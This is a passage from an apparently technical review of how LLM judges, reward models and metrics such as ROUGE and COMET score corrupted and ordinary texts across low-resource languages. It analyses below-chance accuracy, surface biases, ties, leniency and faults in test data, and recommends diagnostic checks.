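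English had the largest drop in score in 11 of the 16 combinations of judge and task. In 13 of the 16, the smallest drop was in one of the four low-resource languages. The clearest exception was ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo on headlines, with average drops of 1.20 points in Urdu, 0.79 in English and 0.34 in German.

Of the 672 averages for single kinds of edit, 53 are negative. They make up about 10% of the averages in the low-resource languages and 5% in the others. But 45 of the 53 come from three very mild edits: replacing a word with a more general one, putting part of a summary into the passive voice, and rewriting a headline in the passive voice or as several short sentences. GPT-4o was instructed not to contradict the original when making these edits, so it isn't a mistake for a judge to score "The hearing will be held on May 19" as highly as "The hearing will take place on May 19".

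Two results are harder to dismiss:

- Gemma-2-9B lowered its score by 1.0 to 1.9 points in six languages when an edit added or removed a negation in a headline. In Urdu, its average score rose by 0.025.
- Qwen-turbo lowered its score by only 0.13 points for the same edit in Hindi, compared with at least 1.29 in every other language. It reacted just as weakly in Hindi when words in the headline changed to ones with a completely different meaning.

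These would be serious failures, because the edited headline contradicts the article. But they could be mistakes in the published tables, which contain some apparent errors. GLM-4-Flash has identical results in French and German for all six summary edits, and the tables list Qwen-turbo's average on Bengali summaries as 0.178, but its six values average about 0.03. The results in the four low-resource languages also call for caution, because GPT-4o translated the originals into those languages and the texts may have been worse before anyone edited them.

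### Far below 50% without corrupted text

The lowest accuracies in these studies come from pairs in which neither answer is a damaged copy of the other. Son and colleagues built 4,981 pairs in 18 languages, of which the foreign-word pairs are about a quarter. The rest came from other sources:

| Part of the benchmark | The worse answer | Examples below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (11 languages) | A model's wrong solution to a maths problem | None |
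| Chat (7) | A reply that people ranked lower | URM, a reward model, in Chinese (46%) |
| Linguistics (6) | A wrong answer about rhymes, spelling order or homophones | Prometheus2-7B in German and Galician (47% each) |
| Foreign words (7) | A damaged copy of the good answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo in Vietnamese and Catalan (49% each) |
| Safety (10) | An unsafe answer, where the better one is a refusal | GPT-4o in all ten languages (31% to 48%) |

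The chat and linguistics results in the table come from 41 and 75 pairs per language, so luck could explain them. The safety results are too low to be explained by luck. Eight of the 12 evaluators averaged below 50% on the safety pairs, and GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the refusal in only 8% of them. An evaluator that favors responses that seem helpful will do badly on these pairs even in a language it handles perfectly.

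Evaluators also score below chance in English. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 7% in English, lower than its 15% in Basque. Tulu 2.5 scored 15% in English and 80% in Thai, so it strongly favoured the unsafe answers in English and the refusals in Thai.

Prometheus2-8x7B comes closest to how one might expect a judge to fail in low-resource languages. It chose the refusal in 89% of pairs in English, but in only 35% in Swahili and 32% in Basque. With 93 pairs, random choices would produce a result as low as the Basque one less than once in a thousand tries. This is good evidence that the judge's preference reversed in Basque, but it covers only refusals, and the judge still scored 60% on the Basque foreign-word pairs.

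Son and colleagues report an average accuracy of 68.9% over the whole benchmark, though the 12 totals in their main results average 66.7%. Both figures combine tests that have little in common. For example, Self-Taught-Evaluator, a 70-billion-parameter judge, scored 98% on foreign words and 54% on safety.

On reasoning tasks, evaluators tended to do better in low-resource languages. GPT-4o chose the correct solution in 90% of Telugu pairs and 78% of English pairs. Son and colleagues think this is because the model that wrote the solutions made more convincing mistakes in English. If so, the gap arose because the English pairs were harder to judge, not because the evaluators were better at judging Telugu.

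### Reversed verdicts in Swahili

KC took ten original texts each in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili, and damaged every text in five ways: cutting off the end, reordering sentences, changing numbers, deleting names, and padding with repeated sentences. Each type of damage had a mild and a severe version, giving 100 pairs per language. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B compressed to run on a laptop, compared every pair in both orders.

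The accuracy formula excludes ties, so chance is 50%. All four accuracies are exact multiples of 1/200, which suggests that the judge never declared a tie in its 200 verdicts per language. If so, we can use the published accuracy and order consistency to calculate how often it chose the same text twice.

In Swahili, the judge's accuracy was 66%, or 132 correct verdicts out of 200. Its order consistency was 48%, so its verdict changed when the order was swapped in 52 of the 100 pairs. Each of those 52 pairs had one correct verdict. The other 80 correct verdicts came from 40 pairs where the judge was right both times, so it must have been wrong both times in the remaining eight.

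| Language | Accuracy | Original both times | Corrupted both times | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67 | 0 | 33 |
| English | 81.5% | 63 | 0 | 37 |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 59 | 5 | 36 |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 40 | 8 | 52 |

In Swahili, the judge could detect some of the damage. It chose the original in both orders in 40 pairs and the corrupted version in both orders in 8, whereas a judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would do each in about 25. KC describes the judge as "effectively flipping a coin" when the order changes, but these results are better than chance. The judge also had no strong preference for one position. In the pairs where its verdict reversed, it chose the first text 22 times and the second 30 times.

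In Swahili, the judge detected padding more easily than the other damage. It preferred the shorter original in 82.5% of the padding comparisons, and its accuracy falls to about 62% when those are excluded. Padding misled the judge more often in Hindi, where it chose the longer, repetitive version 25% of the time, compared with 7.5% in English.

KC combines accuracy and order consistency into a reliability score, with deductions for position bias and for favouring longer texts. Swahili, at 0.550, was the only language below the suggested minimum of 0.65, and Hindi scored highest at 0.714. KC sets its own weights and minimum, so the counts in the table are easier to interpret than these scores.

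All these figures are rough because they come from only ten originals. If verdicts on pairs from the same original had a correlation of 0.2, the 100 Swahili pairs would contain as much information as 36 independent ones, and the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 82%. The corruption rules may also have done more damage in some languages than in others. The rule for deleting names relies partly on capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have.

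### What newer models get wrong

In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) tested GPT-6.1, Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, all newer than GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5. Jev gives a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text, and costs between 1/61 and 1/31 as much as GPT-6.1.

The test used 311 multiple-choice exam questions in 23 languages. The judge saw the question, its four options and one proposed answer, and had to accept or reject that answer. Each question appeared once with the correct answer and once with a wrong option, the same one in every language. As with corrupted pairs, the researchers knew which answer was better from how they built the test, although they didn't damage any text. For such pairs, balanced accuracy equals half-credit accuracy, so chance is 50%.

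Seven of the languages are labeled low-resource in the dataset. Hindi is labeled high-resource, although Chang and colleagues count it as low-resource.

| Language | GPT-6.1 | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.3% | 93.6% | 89.9% |
| Albanian | 96.6% | 92.9% | 87.1% |
| Welsh | 96.8% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
| Tajik | 96.6% | 87.1% | 80.5% |
| Burmese | 94.9% | 83.8% | 66.4% |
| Swahili | 95.2% | 83.1% | 76.2% |
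| Odia | 95.7% | 81.4% | 72.7% |
| Yoruba | 93.1% | 74.9% | 68.8% |
| Average of all 23 languages | 96.1% | 89.6% | 82.9% |

No result is near 50%. GPT-6.1 scores only about four points lower in its worst language than in English, while Qwen3.8-27B scores more than 23 points lower. All three judges do nearly as well in Albanian as in English, so the low-resource label alone doesn't predict how well a judge will do.

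The judges' verdicts on the same answer also varied less between languages than in Fu and Liu's earlier study. Fleiss' kappa was 0.95 for GPT-6.1, 0.81 for Jev and 0.63 for Qwen3.8-27B, compared with an average of about 0.3 in the earlier study. The tasks differ, so better models may not explain all of the increase.

Jev's main problem in low-resource languages was accepting wrong answers that it had rejected in English. These errors made up 8.25% of its verdicts on average. Since half the proposed answers were wrong, Jev made this mistake on about one wrong answer in six. GPT-6.1 did so on about one in 50. Qwen3.8-27B more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct answers that it had accepted in English.

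In a pairwise test, a judge that accepts both the right and the wrong answer produces a tie, not a preference for the wrong one. Jev's probabilities contain more information than its yes-or-no verdicts. Liu and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with half credit for ties. In Yoruba this was 86.6%, compared with a balanced accuracy of 74.9%. Jev usually ranked correct answers above wrong ones, but it accepted too many wrong answers at the standard cut-off of 0.5.

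Translating the instructions into the language of the question didn't help. Jev's balanced accuracy, averaged over 22 languages, was 89.4% with English instructions and 89.2% with translated ones. Liu and colleagues got better results by keeping only the verdicts to which Jev gave a probability of at least 95%. Of these, 99.2% were correct, but they made up only 28% of all verdicts, so a team would need another way to judge the rest.

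### The same judges on human preferences

Liu and colleagues also compared the three judges with human ratings of 5,166 pairs of chatbot replies in 47 language varieties. They left out pairs that people had rated equal and gave half credit when a judge called a tie. Qwen3.8-27B agreed with the human preference in 74.7% of pairs, Jev in 74.6% and GPT-6.1 in 72.0%. GPT-6.1 did slightly worse than the other two here, although it was the best of the three at recognising correct answers.

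The order of the languages changed too. In German, Jev's balanced accuracy on exam answers was 92.8%, but it agreed with only 56.4% of human preferences. In Swahili, the figures were 83.1% and 76.8%. The other two judges also agreed with people more often in Swahili than in German. No variety was below 50% for any judge, and the lowest figure was Jev's 55.1% in Russian.

For Egyptian Arabic written in Latin letters, the judges agreed with 86% to 93% of human preferences, but their ratings had a slightly negative correlation with human ratings (−0.10 to −0.14). The correlation pools replies to different prompts, so it can be low even when a judge is good at comparing two replies to the same prompt.

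Order consistency on these pairs was 94.6% for GPT-6.1, 93.2% for Jev and 76.6% for Qwen3.8-27B. Even the last figure is well above the 48% to 67% that KC found for Qwen2.5-7B, though the texts and languages were different.

### The lowest results side by side

The table gives each study's lowest result by language or group, and lists the two relevant parts of Son and colleagues' benchmark separately. For Chang and colleagues, it uses the averages over all six edits.

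| Study | Bad version | Lowest result | Chance level | Below chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokharel and Agrawal | Shuffled words | Matthews correlation of −0.43, fine-tuned Aya, high-resource group | 0 | Yes |
| Chang and colleagues | Edited headlines and summaries | Average drop of 0.018 points, Qwen-turbo, Urdu summaries | 0 | No |
| Son and colleagues, foreign words | Inserted foreign words | 49.0%, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Catalan | 50% | By one pair, so probably luck |
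| Son and colleagues, safety | Unsafe answer (not corrupted text) | 4%, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Arabic | 50% | Yes, and in English too |
| KC | Five kinds of damage | 66.0%, Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 50% | No |
| Liu and colleagues, exam answers | Wrong answer (not corrupted text) | 66.4%, Qwen3.8-27B, Burmese | 50% | No |

Most of the evaluators in the first five rows date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models have superseded almost all of them, including the judge in KC's 2026 study. Liu and colleagues' results are much more recent, but they come from exam answers and human preferences. None of the five studies tested a 2026 model on deliberately damaged text, so they don't show whether a current judge would detect shuffled words in Yoruba or a missing negation in Urdu.

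## Why an evaluator can do worse than guessing

An evaluator that can't process Yoruba can't distinguish a good Yoruba text from a damaged one, so we might expect it to choose the original about half the time. An accuracy of 38% is harder to explain, because it seems to mean that the evaluator could identify the better text but more often chose the damaged one.

A more likely explanation is that damage also changes a text in ways an evaluator can detect without understanding the text. For example, the damaged text may be longer or contain more common words. If the evaluator favours those features, it will usually prefer the damaged text, unless it understands the language well enough to recognise the damage.

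### A simple model of surface preferences

The model below uses invented numbers and is only an illustration. It splits the gap between the original's score and the corrupted version's score into three parts:

> score gap = a × quality difference + b × surface difference + noise

Both differences are the original's value minus the corrupted version's. The number a measures how strongly the evaluator responds to quality, and b measures how strongly it responds to a surface feature such as length. The noise covers everything else and has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator is right when the gap is above zero.

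Suppose the damage lowers the text's quality by one unit but raises its surface appeal by half a unit. If b is 1, the average gap is a − 0.5.

| Response to quality (a) | Average gap | Accuracy | Accuracy with no surface preference (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 84% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 69% |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 38% | 58% |
| 0 | −0.5 | 31% | 50% |

An evaluator with an a of 1.5 in French and 0.2 in Yoruba would score 84% in French and 38% in Yoruba, even though its surface preference is the same in both. Its response to quality outweighs that preference only in French.

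Weak comprehension causes an inversion only if the surface preference persists in the weaker language and the damage pushes the text in the direction the evaluator favours. If b fell to 0.2 along with a, accuracy would be 54%. If the damage instead made the text half a unit less attractive, an evaluator with no comprehension would score 69% and seem to detect damage. A preference for longer texts could therefore produce a low score on padding and a high score on deleted words, and the average of the two might look like guessing.

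Sham edits, which make the same surface change without lowering quality, can separate the two effects. This evaluator prefers the original to the sham edit 31% of the time in both languages. Subtracting that from its accuracy leaves 53 percentage points in French and 7 in Yoruba. So it responds slightly to damage in Yoruba, although it usually prefers the damaged text.

The clearest inversion found so far is in Pokharel and Agrawal's fine-tuned version of Aya, which favoured shuffled passages much more strongly in high-resource languages. Lost comprehension doesn't explain this, because the model should have understood more in those languages. It is unclear why fine-tuning had this effect.

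### Predictable wording

LLM judges may favour text they would be likely to write. The usual measure of this is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a low probability to a text's words. Most damage raises perplexity, because text with shuffled or missing words is improbable. But some damage could lower it. A dictionary form may be more common than the inflected form it replaces, and a language model's rewrite may be more predictable than a native speaker's original.

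In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how far perplexity explains judges' preferences. They used exam questions in 15 languages, each with a correct answer and a wrong one, so neither answer was a damaged copy of the other. In the experiments on perplexity, the judge usually compared an English answer with one in another language. They measured the judge's preference as the difference between the log probabilities of choosing each answer.

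In the plotted comparisons, a judge called M-Prometheus-14B tended to favour the more predictable answer. The correlation between its preference and the difference in log perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so predictability explained only about 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. Adding the answer's language to the statistical model improved the fit, most for Yoruba and much less for Chinese. The judge was therefore less likely to choose Yoruba answers for some reason that perplexity didn't capture.

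Perplexity may have a larger effect than the one measured here, because it was hard to measure. A judge may assign a low probability to an answer just because of how it is phrased, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers in each judge's own style. They couldn't check all the rewrites by hand, and any errors would weaken the correlation.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* examined how the predictability of a reply related to its score within each language, using four reward models and four kinds of prompt. The direction of the relationship varied with the model and the kind of prompt. One model, URM, gave less predictable replies lower scores on difficult chat prompts in all 23 languages, but higher scores on safety prompts in all 23. Another, BTRM, gave them higher scores on the difficult chat prompts. The study's measure adds up improbability over the whole reply, so it also rises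 with length, and some of these effects may be due to length.

A team therefore can't assume that its evaluator favours predictable wording. Neither study tested whether such a preference leads evaluators to choose damaged texts.

### Length and formatting

An evaluator can detect length in any language. In KC's test, the judge chose the padded, repetitive version in a quarter of the Hindi comparisons. This suggests some bias toward longer text, but a judge scoring below chance would have chosen the padded version more than half the time.

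Arabov and Khaybullina (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, suggest that their LLM judges may have favoured longer texts in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. They adapted six language models to Bashkir and had three small LLM judges compare the models' texts. Native speakers gave YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B an average of 3.28 out of 5 and Mistral-7B only 2.52. But in the judges' comparisons, Mistral-7B won 18 of 34 and YandexGPT won 16 of 36, with no losses for either. Arabov and Khaybullina didn't control for length, and the difference in win rates is so small that it could easily be luck.

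Formatting can affect a judge's choice even when the words are identical. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, showed three judges two copies of the same correct answer, one with a bullet point in front, and asked which was more faithful to the source. In Turkish, DeepSeek chose the bulleted copy 43% of the time when the answer was one or two words long and 81% when it had at least 16 words. GLM's rate fell from 89% for the short answers to 65% for the long ones, and Gemini almost never chose the bulleted copy.

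The two formats always appeared in the same order, so position bias may explain part of these results. Even so, the results show that a preference unrelated to content can grow, shrink or reverse as texts get longer, so a preference measured on short answers may not apply to long ones.

### English answers and mixed-language text

Language models learn from far more English than any other language, so a judge might favour English answers. Zhou and colleagues told their judges to ignore the language of the answers, then compared each judge's accuracy when the correct answer was in English with its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language. A judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second favours English by 30 percentage points.

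Most judges favoured English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, judges differed. Aya Expanse 32B still almost always favoured the English answer, while M-Prometheus-14B almost always favoured the answer in the language of the question.

Each of these answers was in a single language, so they don't show whether a judge would prefer a Yoruba sentence with some English words in it to the same sentence in Yoruba alone. The available evidence suggests it would not. No evaluator clearly scored below chance on Son and colleagues' foreign-word pairs. In the Bashkir study, about 73% of what GPT-2 medium generated was in other languages, mainly English, and both the judges and the native speakers gave it the lowest language score of the six models.

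### Damaged words that match the reference

Overlap metrics have a different weakness. Suppose the reference is "Every student reads a book" and the output is "All the students read books". They share no words. If we replace the nouns in the output with their dictionary forms, it becomes "All the student read book", which shares "student" and "book" with the reference. A metric that counts matching words gives the damaged sentence the higher score.

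Some versions of ROUGE remove English word endings before counting, which prevents this mistake in English. The problem is harder to fix in other languages. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) gives the example of Hausa, where "book" is *littafi* and "books" is *littattafai*, so the plural changes the middle of the word as well as the end. The paper points out that a correct translation can lose credit because it uses a different plural form from the reference.

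Adjovi and colleagues didn't test whether damaged word forms gain credit. Mondshine and colleagues' Hebrew results would fit this explanation, since ROUGE-1 correlated negatively with coherence, and one way they damaged coherence was by replacing words with their dictionary forms. But they didn't separate that kind of damage from the others, so the link is a guess.

### Embeddings that make all texts look alike

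Learned metrics such as COMET first turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. Adjovi and colleagues examined the embeddings that COMET and BERTScore get from a model called XLM-RoBERTa. The model was trained on 100 languages, including Hausa but not Fongbe, a West African language with 2.3 million speakers.

Different texts in the same language should have clearly different embeddings, but their average similarity was 0.995 in Hausa and 0.996 in Fongbe, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Adjovi and colleagues treat anything above 0.95 as "embedding collapse", meaning that the model can hardly tell texts apart. They didn't measure a high-resource language in the same way, so we can't tell whether the problem is specific to low-resource languages.

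If all embeddings are nearly the same, corrupting a translation will barely change its score. In Fongbe, BERTScore gave the four translation systems in the study between 0.832 and 0.884, a narrow range for systems that differed a lot in quality. But small gaps can still be in the right order, and BERTScore ranked the weakest system, Qwen2.5-7B, last in both languages. Embedding collapse alone should therefore push accuracy towards 50% rather than below it.

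COMET's results in Fongbe are more worrying:

| System | BLEU | COMET | Native speakers' rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.18 | 0.356 | 2.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.97 | 0.365 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.87 | 0.375 | 1.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.432 | Not rated |

In Fongbe, COMET ranked the systems in the opposite order to BLEU and gave its lowest score to the system that native speakers rated highest. In Hausa, it ranked Qwen2.5-7B last. The simple model would predict this pattern if COMET stopped responding to quality in Fongbe and some surface feature determined its scores instead.

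The evidence is thin, though. With four systems, an exact reversal would happen by chance one time in 24. The comparison is also between whole systems rather than between originals and damaged copies. The references were poor, and of the 50 the researchers checked, some were in the wrong language and others had garbled characters. COMET calculates its scores using the references, so bad ones may have contributed to the reversal. The feature of Qwen2.5-7B's output that raised its COMET score is also unknown.

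### Why leniency cancels out within a pair

An evaluator may also give everything higher scores in some languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, four LLM judges gave the same replies an average of 3.20 out of 5 in Italian, 3.25 in English and 3.71 in Hindi. The pattern was stronger in the reward models. The correlation between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl was −0.81, though all 23 languages have plenty of text online.

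Leniency matters when a team uses a fixed cut-off, for example to filter out unsafe replies. One reward model, Skywork-LLaMA, gave a passing score to 23% of the English replies and 67% of the same replies in Ukrainian. It gave one bad answer to a question about free speech a score of −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so only the Ukrainian version passed.

The model still scored the better answer to that question higher in both languages. Leniency that adds the same amount to every score cancels out within a pair, so it can't cause an inversion, but it can cause ties on a five-point scale. If a judge would normally score an original 5 and its corrupted version 4, an extra point raises the corrupted version to 5, but the original can't go any higher.

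The study counted a pair as correct if the better reply scored higher or tied, so it would not have revealed such ties. The LLM judges' stable accuracies are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. The reward models rarely tie, and their accuracies were less stable. URM's accuracy fell from 97% on English chat replies to 56% on Hebrew ones, just above chance.

In practice, scores don't differ between languages by just a constant amount. When the researchers subtracted each language's average from the reward models' scores, the gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates shrank from 33.4 percentage points to 11.6. One reason for the remaining gap was that scores were more spread out in English than in Persian, Turkish or Hindi. Another was that the models scored some replies unusually high or low in particular languages, and only this kind of difference can change which of two texts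 gets the higher score.

### Why a compressed scale causes ties

A judge that is weak in a language may give scores near the middle of the scale. In the Bashkir study, the judges' average scores for the six models on grammar, coherence and language ranged from 1.89 to 2.89. The native speakers' averages ranged from 1.16 to 3.82, which is 2.7 times as wide.

If the judges compressed individual scores by the same amount, a text that deserved a 4 would get about 3.0 and one that deserved a 3 would get about 2.6. Both round to 3, so the texts would tie even though the judge had detected part of the difference. Random scoring would also bring the averages closer together, so noise may also contribute to the narrow range.

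The judges had trouble choosing even when they compared two texts directly. The published counts imply 107 comparisons, of which 50 were ties. With that many ties, guessing would give a strict accuracy of about 27%, so 35% would be above chance.

In one comparison in this study, the judges reversed the native speakers' ranking, which compression can't do. For correct use of Bashkir, the judges gave GPT-2 base 2.66 and YandexGPT 2.56, while native speakers gave them 2.33 and 3.82. The judges' gap is small, and the researchers didn't test whether it was significant. Across 100 texts, the correlation between judges and native speakers was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for correct use of the language. The last was not significantly different from zero. These results suggest that the judges could barely assess correct use of Bashkir, rather than that they preferred bad Bashkir.

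### How the prompt and the judge change scores

Changing the prompt can move scores a lot, and the direction depends on which model is the judge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) reports over a million scores that four open models gave in 27 languages, mostly to texts written by people. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, and the choice among nine types of prompt explained 1.2%. The combination of the two explained a further 5.6%, because a prompt that raised one judge's scores could lower another's.

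The clearest example is translating the instructions into the language of the text:

| Language | Change for Aya Expanse 32B | Change for Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | −2.16 | +0.76 |
| Hausa | −1.56 | +1.19 |
| Swahili | −1.20 | +1.33 |
| Persian | −1.19 | +1.25 |
| Average of 19 languages | −0.32 | +0.83 |

A drop of 2.16 is more than half the range of a 1-to-5 scale. Native speakers had checked the translated prompts in only some languages, so a bad translation could be partly to blame in Yoruba. It is unlikely to be the only cause, because Aya's scores also fell by more than a point in Persian, where the prompt had been checked.

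These scores are for single texts, and shifting both scores in a pair equally would not change which text scores higher. But translated instructions may also change how well a judge ranks texts. On machine translations involving African languages, Aya's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.33 with English instructions to 0.22 with translated ones, while Gemma's rose from 0.41 to 0.46. These correlations pool 11 languages, so they could have changed just because scores shifted more in some languages than in others.

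Liu and colleagues found that translating the instructions barely changed Jev's accuracy, so the effect is not universal. A team should test its evaluator with the exact prompt it plans to use, and repeat the test if it changes the prompt or the judge.

### Faults in the test itself

Sometimes an evaluator scores badly because the test data are wrong. Ballı describes an example in Turkish. DeepSeek wrote a correct answer and a wrong one for each of 500 short texts, and the evaluators had to pick the correct one. GLM, one of the evaluators, was right 64% of the time, compared with 96% on an English benchmark. The 32-point gap made GLM look seriously weak in Turkish.

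The result had already appeared in a smaller test with 50 texts, and the larger sample only made it more precise. GLM's developers seemed to have trained it mainly on Chinese and English, which was a plausible cause. GLM's accuracy was 100% when Gemini wrote the answers instead of DeepSeek, which suggested that GLM had a particular problem with DeepSeek's writing. DeepSeek's answers also averaged only about two words, compared with about 45 for Gemini's, and Ballı reasoned that such short answers would be hardest for the judge with the weakest Turkish.

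Ballı then read some of DeepSeek's answers and found that they were fragments or copies. The program limited written answers to five tokens (words or pieces of words), the same limit it used for judging. That is enough to answer "A" or "B" but not to write a sentence. In 81% of the pairs, the supposedly wrong answer was only the start of a phrase, such as "Of course". In another 12%, it was identical to the correct answer, so no judge could have chosen between them. Gemini's answers came from a separate part of the program that didn't have the limit. With the limit corrected, GLM scored 100% on DeepSeek's answers too.

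The larger sample and the change of writer couldn't reveal the fault, because they only tested the judges' choices. The short answers were a clue, but Ballı had explained their length without reading them. The fault pushed accuracy towards 50% because it cut off both answers. If it had cut off only the correct ones, even an excellent judge might have scored far below 50%.

A reversed scale can also make an evaluator score below chance. Adjovi and colleagues used a metric called TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, so lower scores are better. If a program treats higher scores as better, an evaluator that is right on 90% of pairs will appear to be right on 10%. A prompt mistranslated so that 1 becomes the best score could cause the same error in just one language.

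Faults can also be mistaken for sampling error. Adjovi and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4's Hausa translations had a BLEU score of 2.84 on 1,000 sentences, 15.75 on 2,500 and 14.91 on 10,000, and they attribute the low score to sampling. But their 95% interval for the gap between two other systems in Hausa was only about ±0.2 points with 10,000 sentences, which implies about ±0.6 points with 1,000. Sampling can't plausibly explain a 12-point drop, so something probably went wrong with that set of translations or references.

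Some of these faults are easy to catch automatically. Ballı wrote a program to change a number in each of 50 Turkish sentences and made it skip 20 on purpose. Comparing each sentence with its supposedly changed version found all 20. This check finds only identical texts, so it would have missed most of the cut-off answers. A large difference in average length is a warning sign of those, but someone still has to read the texts to find the cause.

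Reading a sample is the best way to find faults that nobody anticipated. If a share p of the items is faulty, the number a person must read to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one is:

> n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

This gives 13 items if 30% are faulty, 21 if 20% are, and 44 if 10% are. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items for each language, each model that wrote the texts and each prompt.

### What to check when accuracy is below 50%

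The checks below start with the quickest. The first two use results the team already has, while the last two require native speakers or new texts.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that confirms it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | Count wins, losses and ties separately | There are at least as many wins as losses | Give half credit for ties, and try a finer scale |
| Small sample | Use a sign test, corrected for the number of languages, then test new pairs | The excess of losses isn't significant, or it disappears in the new pairs | Use a few hundred pairs per language |
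| Data fault | Read 15 to 20 pairs of each kind, compare lengths, look for identical texts and check which end of the scale is best | Some texts are cut off, identical or mislabelled, or the scale is reversed | Fix the fault and run the whole test again |
| Harmless damage | Ask native speakers to compare unlabelled pairs | They often see no difference or prefer the corrupted version | Change the rule or start from better originals |
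| Surface preference | Compare types of damage, and add sham edits that make the same surface change | The evaluator also prefers the sham edits to the originals | Balance the surface feature in the test, and try another prompt or evaluator |

More than one cause may be present, so the team should correct each problem it finds, such as ties or bad pairs, and check whether accuracy is still below chance.

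The evidence for these causes varies. Ties and small samples can produce low figures by arithmetic alone. Ballı's case shows that a data fault can move accuracy by tens of points, and Deviyani and Diaz's random film lists show what happens when corruption doesn't make the output worse. Researchers have also shown that judges have surface preferences, such as favouring English answers. Such a preference could plausibly push accuracy below chance on corrupted pairs in a low-resource language, but tests so far haven't shown this.

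To see how a team might test it, take language B from the earlier example, where a judge had 40 wins, 72 losses and 88 ties. The sign test has already ruled out ties and made luck unlikely. Suppose the team finds no faults in the data, and native speakers confirm that the corrupted versions are worse. The 200 pairs contain 50 of each type of damage, with these invented results:

| Damage | Effect on length | Wins | Losses | Ties |
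|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentences | Longer | 3 | 33 | 14 |
| Irrelevant sentence | Longer | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Shuffled words | None | 12 | 9 | 29 |
| Deleted words | Shorter | 20 | 5 | 25 |

The judge usually rates the longer text higher, whether or not it is the damaged one. When the lengths are equal, it rates the intact text higher about as often as the damaged one. If its scale were reversed, it would tend to rate the damaged text higher for every type of damage it could detect.

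The team could confirm this with sham edits that make a text slightly longer without harming it, such as changing "said he was tired" to "said that he was tired". If the judge picks the longer version there too, length is the likely cause. Keeping only pairs of equal length would remove the inversion from the results, but it wouldn't make the judge useful. Its 12 wins, 9 losses and 29 ties on shuffled words give little sign that it can detect damage in this language, so the team should look for another judge.

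## Whether a pass predicts agreement with people

High accuracy on corrupted pairs shows that an evaluator can detect the kinds of damage in the test. Whether it also agrees with people about ordinary outputs depends on the task. In question answering, the metrics that detect damage well have tended to agree best with people. In translation and summarisation, this relationship has been much less reliable.

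### Ranking metrics by damage and by human ratings

*LLM as a Meta-Judge* compared the two rankings directly, using datasets that already had human ratings. The researchers had a language model rewrite the reference texts at six levels of damage, from 0 for a harmless paraphrase to 5 for severe false content. They then calculated two numbers for each metric:

- its Spearman correlation with human ratings of real outputs
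- its Spearman correlation with the damage levels, with the sign reversed so that a good metric gets a positive number.

The meta-correlation is the Spearman correlation between these two lists of numbers. It is 1 if both methods rank the metrics in the same order. Suppose four metrics have correlations of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 with human ratings, and 0.40, 0.45, 0.20 and 0 with damage. Only the top two change places, so the meta-correlation is 0.8.

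The study ranked 28 metric settings, four for each of seven metrics, including ROUGE, chrF and COMET. Three language models wrote the damaged texts, each with and without examples in the prompt, so every dataset has six results:

| Task | Language | Lowest meta-correlation | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about local knowledge | Czech | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Questions about local knowledge | Slovak | 0.77 | 0.96 |
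| Questions about local knowledge | Ukrainian | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Reading comprehension | English | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Summarisation | English | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| Translation | Czech–Ukrainian | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Translation | English–Czech | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Translation | English–Icelandic | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Translation | Xhosa–Zulu | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Translation | English–Hausa | 0.03 | 0.54 |

The Czech and Slovak questions provide the best evidence for testing metrics on damaged text. Rewording the damage instructions hardly changed the Czech result.

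The high figures for Czech–Ukrainian translation are partly an artefact. The standard version of ROUGE discards most Cyrillic letters, so its scores on Ukrainian text were almost meaningless. It did very badly by both methods, which made the two rankings more alike. The damaged texts exposed this broken metric without any human ratings, which is a practical use of the test.

The researchers suggest that the results for Hausa, Zulu and Xhosa were weak because language models are less able to corrupt text in a controlled way in those languages. Qwen 3's corrupted texts gave the highest meta-correlation for the Czech questions and the lowest for Hausa. But English–Czech did no better than English–Icelandic, so a shortage of training data can't be the whole explanation. Another likely cause is that the metrics hardly differed in how well they agreed with people. In Hausa, 24 of the 28 settings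 had correlations of between 0.15 and 0.20 with human ratings. A little noise in the ratings could reorder these settings, so no test could predict their order well.

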